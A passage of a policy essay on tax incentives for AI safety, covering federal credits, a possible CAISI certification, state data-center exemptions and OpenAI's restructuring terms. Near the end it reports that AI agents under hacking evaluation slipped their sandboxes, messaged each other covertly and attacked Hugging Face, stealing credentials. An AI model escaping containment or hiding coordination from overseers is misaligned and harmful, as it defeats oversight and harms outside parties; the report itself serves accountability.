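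The customer credit would have the most effect while only some developers held a certificate. Once all the leading developers had one, none would have a price advantage, and the government would be paying a tenth of its taxpayers' AI bills. On $100 billion of certified sales a year, that would be $10 billion, much of it for services customers would have bought anyway. Certifiers could keep raising the standard, as Arbel proposes, so that developers had to keep improving to stay certified.

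An earlier draft of Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future* also proposed escalating tax penalties. Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed the draft, describes surcharges on companies that take preventable risks, and repayment of past benefits when a subsidized company's system causes a significant safety failure. Unlike a fine, repayment alone can't exceed the benefits a company has received. A developer that has claimed $50 million of credits can lose no more than that, however much damage its model does. Repayment also gives companies a reason to hide accidents, unless those that report promptly repay less.

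Eyal-Cohen, who also publishes as Mirit Eyal, has since applied the idea to innovation incentives in general. Harpaz (2026), in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, summarizes her argument that the government, by sharing the cost of risky research, makes the public an involuntary insurer against the harm that research may cause. Her model law would tie these tax breaks to a company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance and take them back from companies that fall short. ESG scores are a poor guide to AI safety, because a developer might raise its average by buying cleaner electricity without doing any more testing on its models.

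Money for safety can also make a race between AI developers more dangerous. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen and colleagues, 2023) models developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. Subsidizing a developer much more concerned with safety than its rivals often made the outcome safer, but subsidizing one that was only somewhat more concerned could often do harm. The model deals with the price of computing rather than a safety credit, but the result is still relevant because a company that receives a credit for safety research it had already planned can spend the savings on anything, including performance.

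### Existing credits that depend on another agency

Adding a safety condition to an existing tax credit would require a body that can judge compliance, and the IRS has no experience judging AI models. Congress faced the same problem with tax credits involving wages, rare diseases and historic buildings, and each time it gave part of the decision to a specialist agency.

| Credit | Specialist agency | What the agency decides |
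|---|---|---|
| Clean-energy credits | Department of Labor | The minimum wages for each kind of work and place |
| Orphan drug credit | Food and Drug Administration | Whether a drug is for a rare disease |
| Rehabilitation credit | National Park Service | Whether the work respects a building's historic character |

The clean-energy credits are the closest precedent for adding a condition to an existing tax break. Under section 45(a) of the tax code, a qualifying power plant gets a base credit of 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, before inflation adjustments. Section 45(b)(6) multiplies that credit by five if the builder pays prevailing wages and employs enough registered apprentices. A wind farm producing 300 million kilowatt-hours a year would receive $4.5 million a year if it met these rules and $0.9 million if it didn't, a difference of $36 million over the ten years of the credit.

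The IRS's *Increased Amounts of Credit or Deduction for Satisfying Certain Prevailing Wage* (2024) explains how a builder can correct an underpayment of wages. The builder pays each affected worker the missing wages with interest, and pays the IRS $5,000 per worker. If it broke the rules intentionally, it owes three times the back pay and $10,000 per worker. It loses the larger credit if it doesn't pay within 180 days of the IRS's final finding. Plants under one megawatt and projects begun before January 29, 2023 get the full credit without meeting the wage and apprenticeship rules.

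Congress cut back several clean-energy credits in 2025, but the multiplier was still in the regulations in early 2026, as CustomsMobile's *Rules relating to the increased credit amount for prevailing wage and apprenticeship* shows.

The orphan drug credit, which Arbel uses as the model for a safety research credit, pays for research directly by covering 25% of the cost of human trials of drugs for rare diseases. Under section 45C, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Clinical testing expenses for certain drugs for rare diseases or conditions*, testing counts only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has designated the drug. A disease qualifies if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans, or if the company can't reasonably expect American sales to cover the drug's cost. Companies may not claim the credit for grant-funded work, or claim the ordinary research credit on the same costs.

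Hundreds of orphan drugs have won approval since Congress created the orphan drug credit in 1983. Arbel treats these approvals as a success for the credit, but the same law also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the approvals alone do not show how much the credit contributed. In 2017, Congress cut the rate from 50% to 25%, according to Counsel Stack's *Clinical testing expenses for certain drugs for rare diseases or conditions*. Eyal (2026), an academic admirer of the credit, lists an unfinished article titled "Clawing Back the Orphan Drug Windfall", which suggests doubts about who benefits.

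The FDA's designation is also easier to decide than eligibility for an AI credit would be. The agency can settle most cases by the number of patients with a disease, without judging whether the research is good. There is no similar count for distinguishing safety research from capability research.

The rehabilitation credit depends on a judgment of the work's quality. The owner of a historic building can claim 20% of the cost of restoring it, spread over five years. Section 47(c)(2)(C) requires the Secretary of the Interior to certify to the Treasury that the work is consistent with the building's historic character. The National Park Service decides this on the Secretary's behalf, using published standards. It normally reviews the plans before work begins and the building afterward. If the owner makes damaging changes within five years of completion, the Park Service can revoke the certificate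 and the owner may have to repay part of the credit.

### How CAISI might certify a developer

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, could fill the Park Service's role if Congress first gave it the authority. A developer would submit its plans for evaluating its models and protecting their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. CAISI would review the plans early in the year, check later that the developer had carried them out, and issue a certificate for that tax year, which the developer would attach to its tax return. The IRS would check the certificate and the arithmetic without having to judge the developer's safety practices.

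Congress could borrow the clean-energy formula and pay the full research credit to certified developers and a fifth of it to others. The developer in the earlier example would get $980 million a year with a certificate and $196 million without one, a difference of $784 million.

Suppose, as before, that tests and security cost $200 million and each day of delay to a release costs $20 million. The developer would then accept a delay of at most 29 days in exchange for the credit.

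Under the clean-energy rules, a builder that asks a registered program for apprentices and gets no answer within five business days counts as having met the apprenticeship requirement. Congress could likewise treat a developer as certified if CAISI missed a deadline. The deadline would have to be realistic, since an overloaded office would otherwise approve models by default.

CAISI is small for such a job. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Congress gave it at most $10 million for fiscal 2026, about 1% of the credit at stake for the one developer in the example. CAISI could charge developers for reviews, as the Park Service charges building owners, and use the fees to hire more evaluators. It would still need staff before the first applications arrived.

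Certification would also need standards. The Park Service can compare a new window with the old one, but experts still disagree about which tests show that a model is safe. CAISI could more reliably certify that a developer had taken specified steps, such as running a set of dangerous-capability tests, giving outside evaluators access and meeting a security standard for its model weights. Such a certificate would not show that the model was safe, but developers would be tempted to advertise it as proof.

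Congress would also have to choose how much of a company's credit to put at risk. If uncertified companies received only a fifth of their usual credit, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla could lose about $7 billion of their combined $8.8 billion in research credits, even though much of their research has nothing to do with AI models. Limiting the condition to AI research would be more proportionate, but the IRS would again have to sort research by subject, and companies would have a reason to label AI work as something else. An exemption for companies that train no frontier models, similar to the one for small power plants, would at least spare most claimants.

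The overlap between safety and capability research matters less with certification. A company could not earn its certificate by calling capability research "alignment", because CAISI would examine its tests and security rather than its research budget. This is the main advantage of a safety condition over a safety research credit. The main disadvantage is that the condition would pay nothing for research beyond the required steps, and safety may depend on methods that nobody has invented yet.

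### Tax secrecy, late audits and firms without profits

Section 6103 of the tax code forbids the IRS from disclosing information from tax returns, with limited exceptions. The ban covers even the fact that a company claimed a credit. If an IRS auditor found that a developer had claimed the cost of tests it never ran, the auditor could not tell CAISI unless an exception applied.

Section 6103 restricts what the IRS can tell CAISI, which is a serious problem for a safety research credit that the IRS runs largely alone. The restriction matters less when a company applies for a certificate first, because CAISI gets its information from the developer rather than from a tax return, and Section 6103 doesn't restrict what CAISI tells the IRS. Congress could also require developers to consent to the IRS sharing their tax information as a condition of certification, or write a specific exception to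 Section 6103, as it has for many other agencies. CAISI could publish the names of certified developers, though the public still wouldn't know how much credit each one had claimed.

Audits are a harder problem because they happen so late. The IRS generally has three years after a company files its return to challenge it, and disputes can last much longer. A developer might release a model in January 2026, file its return in October 2027 and face a challenge in October 2030, when the model would probably be long obsolete. A worker who gets back pay with interest four years late is roughly as well off as the law intended, but testing a model in 2030 cannot undo harm it did in 2026. Certification moves the main check earlier and leaves the audit to deal with false statements and errors. Letting companies correct mistakes after a final finding, as the clean-energy rules do, would suit missing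 paperwork but not a missing safety test.

Companies without a tax bill would feel little of this pressure if they could only carry their credits forward. In the earlier example, a five-year wait cut the value of a $100 million credit to about $62 million. If the company could sell the credit to a profitable one for 90 cents on the dollar, it would have $90 million now and a stronger reason to seek certification. The clean-energy law already allows such sales and, in some cases, lets the recipient take the credit as a government payment. Haykel suggests similar options for AI developers that operate at a loss. Either option would cost the Treasury more, because some credits would otherwise expire unused.

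OpenAI's recent lobbying suggests that the research credit matters even to a developer without profits. In June 2026 the company asked the Treasury to relax the 1989 rule on rented computers, under which a developer that reserves whole clusters may get no credit for them. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) supports the change and proposes a presumption that a developer is buying a service if the cloud company owns and maintains the equipment, keeps it off the developer's premises and bears the risks of ownership.

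The request gives Congress leverage. It could extend the credit to reserved computing by statute, but only for certified developers. At an effective rate of about 8%, the extension would be worth about $400 million a year to a company renting $5 billion of computing annually. A developer that refused certification would be no worse off than under a strict reading of today's rule, so the condition would be harder to describe as a penalty. Congress would lose this leverage if the Treasury relaxed the rule first, without conditions.

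### Grants, AI taxes and regulation

The government could instead pay for safety research directly. A grant doesn't depend on the recipient's profits, and the government can choose the project before it pays. Suppose a developer would spend $40 million on safety research without a credit, and the government offers a 25% credit on all such spending. If the developer then spends $50 million, the Treasury pays $12.5 million for $10 million of extra research. The same amount in grants would buy $12.5 million of extra research, provided that recipients did not cut their own safety budgets in response. If the credit instead led the developer to spend $60 million, it would cost $15 million and produce $20 million of extra research, more than the same amount in grants could buy.

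The evidence on large companies in the previous section favors grants, since the OECD found that each unit of tax support produced only 0.4 units of extra research. The best argument for a credit is that, as Haykel points out, the leading developers have the expertise and the closest view of the most advanced models, which grants to universities can't easily replace. Grants would work better alongside a condition requiring developers to give outside researchers access to those models.

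Other scholars would tax AI instead of subsidizing safety. In a lecture included in Marquette University's *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah proposes taxes on "autonomous AI", defined partly by its ability to learn from its own experience. Faivre and Cen consider taxes a good way to discourage measurable harms, such as heavy use of water and electricity. They are more cautious about catastrophic risk, because nobody can estimate the probability or cost of a disaster reliably enough to set the right tax. Companies may also treat a tax as a fee for carrying on as before. Similarly, a company could treat the loss of its research credit as a fee for releasing an untested model.

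A law requiring every frontier developer to run the tests would remove that choice and pay no windfalls. If lawmakers can agree on what developers must do, regulation is the more direct tool. Faivre and Cen see taxes as a complement to regulation, as does Arbel, who hopes that tax incentives will produce the tests and standards that later rules require. Arbel also says these incentives have little downside, which understates the cost of relabeling and windfalls.

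The tax route has one political advantage. The Senate can pass major tax changes by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Congress used reconciliation in 2022 to pass the clean-energy credits together with their wage and apprenticeship rules, so a condition on a tax credit can pass this way. An AI safety condition might not, because Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to another purpose. The president can also veto a reconciliation bill like any other.

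## State tax exemptions for data centers

State sales tax exemptions are simpler than the federal tax breaks. A company that buys servers for a qualifying data center pays no sales tax on them. In Northern Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centers in the world, the tax would otherwise be about 6%. The state would receive 4.3 percentage points of that, and the rest would go to local and regional bodies.

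Suppose a company buys $1 billion of servers there and replaces them every five years at the same price. The exemption saves it $60 million at the start and again after 5, 10 and 15 years, or $240 million over two decades. At a 10% discount rate, these savings are worth about $135 million when the data center opens. The savings are permanent, whereas the federal write-offs for servers mostly postpone tax.

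Companies' repeated server purchases would also help a state enforce a safety condition. If a company stopped complying, the state could tax its next batch of servers, which is easier than recovering taxes it waived years ago.

Many local governments also tax the equipment every year, and some lower the rate to attract data centers. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's auditor, JLARC, calculates that $150 million of computer equipment would bring one county $10.8 million in tax over five years and another only $0.4 million. The $10.4 million difference is larger than the $9 million the sales tax exemption would save on the same equipment.

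### Virginia's terms and costs

Virginia created a narrow exemption in 2008 and a broad one in 2010, partly to compete with North Carolina, which had just won large data centers from Google and Apple. To qualify, a company must invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs that pay at least 1.5 times the local average wage. In distressed areas, $75 million and 10 jobs are enough. JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) explains that the company can buy tax-free from the start but must repay the tax if it misses its targets by an agreed date, generally within three years.

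The exemption expires in 2035, but companies that invest far more can keep it longer. Those that invest $100 billion and create 2,500 jobs can keep it until 2050. By late 2024, only Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had obtained an extension.

The last two rows of the table come from the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), and the others come from JLARC.

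| Fiscal year | Tax forgone | Taxes counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $3 million | State only |
| 2015 | $93 million | State only |
| 2023 | $929 million | State, local and regional |
| 2024 | $1.29 billion | State, local and regional |
| 2025 | $1.94 billion | State, local and regional |

The companies reported buying $33.2 billion of exempt equipment and adding 1,610 jobs in 2025. The state did not verify the figures they reported for 2024 and 2025. Data centers received more than half of the $5.2 billion that Virginia spent on business incentives between 2015 and 2024, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025).

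### How much investment the exemption attracted

The most influential estimate comes from JLARC's 2019 report, which credited the exemption with up to 90% of the economic activity of the data centers that used it. JLARC's consultants at the University of Virginia estimated that the exemption was worth 21% of the data centers' operating costs over 20 years. They converted that percentage into an effect on investment using a general scale by the economist Timothy Bartik. JLARC acknowledged that the scale doesn't account for electricity, land, fiber or customers.

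In 2024, JLARC said the exemption's importance could not be determined precisely. Company representatives unanimously told its staff that letting the exemption expire would hurt Virginia's ability to attract and keep data centers, but they had an obvious interest in saying so. JLARC also observed that the two major American markets without an exemption, in California and northern New Jersey, are smaller than their locations would suggest. High land and electricity costs could also explain this.

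Georgia's first study borrowed the 90% figure in 2022. Its second, *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd 2025), produced the 30% estimate mentioned earlier. It used a national database of data centers and a statistical model that accounted for electricity prices, wages, the supply of workers and lasting differences between places. This is better evidence than a scale based on cost alone, although the model had to estimate data center employment from floor space.

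The two estimates conflict less than they appear to. Companies first rule out places with natural hazards, poor infrastructure or expensive power, and consider tax breaks only once they have a short list. An exemption can then decide between two similar sites.

Virginia's tax department still assumes that 90% of data center investment would not have come without the exemption. It estimates that the investments of 2024 and 2025 will bring state and local governments $5.3 billion over five years, at a cost of $3.2 billion in lost sales tax, for a net gain of $2.1 billion. Without the exemption, the other 10% of the investment would have brought in about $0.9 billion in sales and other taxes.

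The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. If the exemption caused a share *s* of the investment, Virginia without it would collect

(1 − *s*) × ($5.3 billion + $3.2 billion).

This equals the present $2.1 billion when *s* is about 75%. Below that share, the exemption loses money for Virginia's governments. If *s* were 30%, as in Georgia, they would be about $3.9 billion better off without the exemption, though Georgia's figure may not apply to Virginia.

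Most of the revenue in this calculation is local, so the state government recovers less. JLARC estimates that the state gets back 48 cents per dollar of state tax forgone, slightly more than the 41 cents it gets back on its average incentive. *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd* (2026), an opinion column in Cardinal News, defends the exemption by arguing that each dollar produces $6.10 of personal income, a ratio that only the state's grants exceed. But personal income is not state revenue, and this ratio also depends on how much activity the exemption caused.

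### Moving a data center and adding research

Suppose a company will build one $10 billion data center in either Virginia or North Carolina, and it chooses Virginia because of the state's tax exemption. Virginia gains $10 billion of investment it would not otherwise have had, but total investment in the country is unchanged, and the company trains the same models it would have trained in North Carolina.

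Much of Virginia's additional investment would probably have been made elsewhere without the exemption. Company representatives told JLARC that without it they would build only what was "absolutely necessary" in the state, and that development would probably shift to other markets. The 90% figure could therefore be correct for Virginia even if the exemption had almost no effect on AI research worldwide.

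Together, state exemptions may still lead companies to buy more servers. *State Responses to Data Center Growth* (Miller 2026), from the National Conference of State Legislatures, counts 37 states with a sales tax exemption for data centers, and a few others have no sales tax. For a large buyer, the combined effect resembles a national price cut of several percent. If a 6% cut led companies to buy 6% more servers, each dollar of lost tax would add about a dollar of servers. But only some of those servers would be used for AI research, and if chips were scarce, the tax break might raise their price instead of the number in use.

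If a developer refused a state's safety condition and built its data center elsewhere, the world would lose little research, but the state would lose construction work and tax revenue. The benefits of safer models would go mostly to people outside the state. Each state therefore has a weaker reason to insist on a condition than the country as a whole does.

### The cuts of 2026

States are now reconsidering the exemptions for other reasons. By April 2026, legislators in at least 28 of the 38 states with data center incentives had considered ending or shrinking them, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported in *Data Centers Used To Be A Prize. States Are Having Second Thoughts* (Plautz and Tomich, 2026). Few of the bills passed. *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026), a review by the liberal Center on Budget and Policy Priorities,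 found that eight states enacted limits and only Maine repealed all its data center subsidies.

| State | Action in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Maine | Repealed all data center tax subsidies |
| Arizona | Paused its exemption through June 2029 |
| Oregon | Paused subsidies pending a study |
| Alabama | Tightened time limits |
| Illinois, Massachusetts, Ohio | Governors paused incentive programs |
| Nebraska | Governor cut off access to the main business incentive program |
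| Virginia | Kept its exemption and added a tax on data centers' electricity |

More cuts may follow in 2027. Texas Governor Greg Abbott has made repeal a priority for the next session, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Wisconsin will forgo $1.5 billion on the initial construction of four projects and then $369 million a year, according to a state audit cited in Beecher Local's *States pushing back on data center sales tax breaks* (2026).

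Virginia's Senate wanted to end the state's tax exemption for data centers in 2027, and the dispute held up the state budget until late June. Under the compromise, data centers keep the exemption but pay an electricity tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026) notes that the state will refund any revenue from the tax above $600 million a year. The tax therefore recovers at most about 31% of what the exemption cost in 2025.

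Good Jobs First's *Shutting Down Data Center Subsidies* argues against the exemptions because companies need data centers with or without them. National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* defends them with the neutrality argument described earlier, and JLARC partly agrees, since Virginia also exempts production equipment in other capital-intensive industries. But a neutral exemption would also cover a Virginia firm that buys $1 million of servers for its own office, and Virginia's excludes that firm because its purchase is far below the $150 million threshold.

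### What states ask for in return

Most exemptions already have conditions, chiefly on investment and jobs.

| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| Investment | 32 states set a minimum, between $5 million and $500 million |
| Jobs | Georgia requires 25 in its larger counties and as few as 5 in the smallest |
| Wages | Mississippi requires at least 125% of the state average |
| Energy | A Virginia bill to require renewable energy and storage failed in 2026 |
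| Water | Illinois's governor has asked lawmakers for new permit rules |
| Disclosure | Virginia requires annual reports but publishes only totals |
| Repayment | Georgia can demand a bond of up to $20 million, which a company forfeits if it invests too little |

JLARC, Justice and Shepherd, and CBPP surveyed the terms of state exemptions and reported no requirement to test AI models or protect their weights. None of them looked specifically for such requirements, so they may have missed an obscure one, but the political debate has been about electricity, water, jobs and revenue.

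Some governors have used the exemptions as leverage. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker paused the incentives after lawmakers failed to act on his plan to protect residents from higher electricity bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Joins Ohio in Ordering Pause on Data Center Tax Credits* (2026). A governor concerned about AI safety could also pause the incentives to press lawmakers for safety requirements.

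A state agency could rely on someone else's certificate, as the IRS could. JLARC suggested this for energy, with the exemption available only to data centers certified to an international energy management standard. For safety practices, a state could accept a certificate from a private auditor, or one from CAISI if Congress created it. JLARC warned that extra terms would make the exemption harder to use and could make it less effective at attracting investment.

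### Owners, tenants and developers

The exemption goes to whoever buys the equipment, and that company may have no control over how anyone tests an AI model. Some technology companies own their data centers and train models in them, while others lease whole buildings. In a colocation data center, the owner provides space, power and cooling to tenants, often 20 or more, who bring their own servers. The owner signs the agreement with Virginia, and the tenants join it.

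In Wisconsin, OpenAI, Oracle and Vantage Data Centers share a $15 billion project. Vantage develops data centers, Oracle rents out computing power and OpenAI trains models. If Oracle bought the servers, a safety condition on the tax exemption would apply to Oracle, even though OpenAI would decide how to test the models.

Oracle could pass the condition on to OpenAI by writing it into their contract. This would be practical where a single developer uses the whole site for years, but much harder for a cloud company whose customers change by the hour, or for a colocation owner who can't see what runs on tenants' machines. A state could exempt small customers and withdraw the tax break only from servers that a noncompliant developer used, but it would then need records of who used which servers.

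Security standards suit these tax exemptions better than model testing does. A data center's owner already controls the fences, the doors and the list of people who may enter, and a thief who reached the servers might be able to copy the model weights stored there. A state could reasonably make the owner responsible for physical security and leave model testing to rules that apply directly to developers.

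### When a neighbor offers the same exemption

A developer can also avoid a state's condition by building somewhere else. Suppose it buys $5 billion of servers a year in one state and saves $300 million in sales tax. If it had no alternative, it would be worth accepting a safety condition that costs $200 million a year. But if a neighboring state offers the same exemption with no safety terms, and a site there costs only $50 million a year more, the developer will move.

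Companies have pressured states over tax breaks. ProPublica and The Seattle Times reported that Yahoo and Microsoft halted expansions in Washington State around 2008, after officials ruled that the companies did not qualify for a tax break. The governor then proposed a partial tax rebate for rural data centers. A data center broker told Fortune (2025) that for the largest companies, a state without an exemption is "often a nonstarter".

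AI training is probably easier to move than most computing. Banks and video services need servers near their customers to avoid delays, and being close to customers is one of Northern Virginia's main attractions. Training a language model doesn't require this, so developers can do it wherever land and power are available. A state therefore has the least influence over the data centers where dangerous new abilities are most likely to emerge. It could exempt the servers that must stay near customers only if the developer met its terms everywhere, but it would then be trying to govern training in other states. Federal pressure on states that regulate AI makes this approach riskier.

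Several states could adopt the same condition together. If exemptions in three states each saved a developer $300 million a year, and no comparable site existed outside the group, refusing the condition would cost the developer $900 million a year. But each state that joins makes it more profitable for a state outside the group to offer an unconditional exemption.

A state has more leverage over data centers that already exist, because moving them is expensive. But changing the terms during an agreement could lead to a lawsuit, a possibility JLARC raised about Amazon's extension. Virginia could avoid this by attaching safety terms to any extension beyond 2035 for companies that have no right to one yet. Companies consider costs over 15 to 20 years when they choose a site, so they already have a reason to bargain over the terms after 2035.

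## OpenAI's charitable status and the attorneys general's safety terms

Two states have already obtained safety terms from a frontier AI developer. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity incorporated in Delaware and run from California, so it needed both states' attorneys general to accept its plan to become a more conventional company. They accepted it in October 2025, on conditions that included safety.

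### What charitable status gives and asks

Section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code exempts charities from income tax, and donors can deduct their gifts. A $100 gift now saves a donor in the top tax bracket up to $35 in tax, compared with up to $39.60 when OpenAI was founded. Donors who give shares that have risen in value can also avoid the capital gains tax they would owe if they sold them.

In return, a charity must serve a public purpose, and its earnings may not enrich insiders such as founders and directors, though it can pay them reasonable salaries. Scientific research qualifies only if the charity carries it out "in the public interest". Under Treasury regulations, research meets this test if the charity makes the results, including patents and formulas, available to the public on equal terms, does the research for a government, or directs it toward a public benefit, such as curing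 a disease or publishing useful scientific information. Product testing that ordinarily accompanies commercial operations does not count as scientific research.

None of these grounds concerns safety. A charity that posted a dangerous model's weights online would easily meet the first, while one that withheld them as a precaution would have to rely on one of the others.

The charity's exemption does not cover a company it owns, because tax law treats a corporation and its shareholders as separate taxpayers. OpenAI's for-profit corporation owes the ordinary 21% tax on any profit it makes. If the charity sold ChatGPT subscriptions itself, it would probably owe the same tax, since charities pay tax on businesses unrelated to their purpose. But the charity generally owes little or nothing on dividends or gains from selling shares.

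### What the status was worth to OpenAI

OpenAI has said it received about $130 million in donations. Elon Musk, one of its founders, gave $38 million of that, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). If all the donors deducted their gifts at the top income tax rates of the time, the government gave up roughly $50 million in tax. Gifts of appreciated shares could have raised the cost to about $80 million. The tax exemption for OpenAI's own income added little, because it had hardly any income besides gifts.

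Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, according to the Daily Journal. That was about 77 times the total the donors had given.

How much research the tax relief added depends on how much the donors would have given without it. At a 40% tax rate, gifts of $130 million cost the donors $78 million after tax. If they would have given only $78 million without the deduction, it added $52 million of research for $52 million of lost tax. If they would have given the full $130 million anyway, it added no research. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because the main donors were very rich and professed strong views about who should control advanced AI, but nobody has measured the effect.

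OpenAI's charitable status may have helped it more by attracting people than through the tax deduction. Sam Altman, now its chief executive, said in 2017 that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders", as quoted in *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, part of a campaign against the restructuring. Wojciech Zaremba, another founder, told Wired in 2016 that he had turned down offers of two to three times his market value to join. Ilya Sutskever, also a founder, wrote in an email that year, which OpenAI later published, that sharing research openly helped with recruitment. The *First Amended Complaint* (2024) in Musk's lawsuit against the company lists recruiting among his contributions, along with money and advice. These accounts come from interested parties, and they credit the mission and the openness as much as the tax status. Still, a few researchers who accepted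 less than the market offered could easily have been worth more to OpenAI than the deduction.

This advantage shrank as computing costs grew. A charity can't sell shares to investors or give them to employees, and in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could offer stakes to both, with a cap on investors' returns. The subsidiary did most of the research that led to ChatGPT, using private money.

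### How the states came to set terms

A charity's assets must remain devoted to its purpose even if its leaders change their minds, and state attorneys general enforce this rule. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, wherever they are incorporated.

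In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's control. In a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation, California nonprofits accused OpenAI of failing to protect assets held for charity. OpenAI (2025) told the attorney general that it fully complied with its obligations and would continue to do so. By then it had changed the plan after pressure from both attorneys general and agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

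The states had far more leverage than the tax relief alone would have given them, because part of a large SoftBank investment depended on OpenAI finishing its restructuring by the end of 2025. A lawsuit by either state could have delayed the restructuring for years.

The table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

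| Subject | Before | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
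| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| State oversight of the business | Through the nonprofit's control | Almost none | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed terms |

The attorneys general won a great deal relative to the proposal, but the nonprofit still lost the general control of the business and the claim to the largest profits that it had under OpenAI's earlier structure. The earlier structure seems the fairer baseline, because charity law protected those rights before OpenAI asked to change them. But that structure showed a conspicuous weakness in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

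### The terms of October 2025

The restructuring turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The foundation will get more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. Not For Private Gain worries that this reward could make the foundation favor speed over caution.

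Most of the foundation's power comes from a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, as well as the right to remove them. Under the company's charter, other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Because the foundation has 26% of the votes, removing a director over its opposition would require about nine-tenths of the other shares, and the foundation would still choose the replacement.

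The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance the two, and generally only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong.

A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board reviews how the company develops and deploys its models. It can require safeguards or stop a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company must also sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. The exact extent of these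 powers is hard to judge from outside because the September 2024 board resolution that defines them is unpublished.

The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a reduction in the rights of its special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. California can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review the changes covered by the 21-day rule. Three weeks gives the state time to go to court, but the memorandum gives it no veto, and the foundation's board can give up the special shares.

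Senior company officials must be available to meet with the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year. The company must publish an annual report on its mission. Disputes go to the state court in San Francisco. Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's summary requires OpenAI to report safety incidents. The memorandum also sets no fine and requires no repayment if OpenAI breaks the terms.

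Critics doubted that the foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman in 2023 is an exception, though its reversal mostly supports Weissman's argument. The foundation and the company also had the same directors except for Kolter, so the directors supervising the company for the charity were supervising themselves.

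### The terms in use

The best evidence that the committee has acted is Kolter's 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit, which Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes in a review of OpenAI's compliance. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that the company had not resisted. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models these were or how long the delays lasted. If the committee would have asked for the same delays under the old structure, the 2025 terms preserved an existing practice.

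A much harder test came in the summer, while OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of unreleased models inside sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to isolate them. About 1,200 AI agents found a way to exchange messages and files, and in July around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI discovered its role only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

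There had been warnings. According to Not For Private Gain, agents had been using an improvised message board since May 12. On June 27, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4, agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests.

The committee's best-known power, blocking releases, could not help because the models attacked Hugging Face before any release. Its formal authority also covers development, so it could have demanded better sandboxes or a halt to the tests. But it could have done so only if someone had told it about the warnings, and there is no public record of whether anyone did. Similarly, the duty to consider only the mission binds the directors, but employees seem to have made the decisions that mattered in June and July.

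OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, made up of part-time directors, has its own staff for this work, although the foundation has hired people to give away money. It also found that OpenAI had not yet named a second director to serve only on the foundation's board, with the deadline a few weeks away. The campaign opposed the restructuring from the start, so it has reason to judge the record harshly, but its account of the attack relies largely on OpenAI's own disclosures.

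### Investigations and a lawsuit

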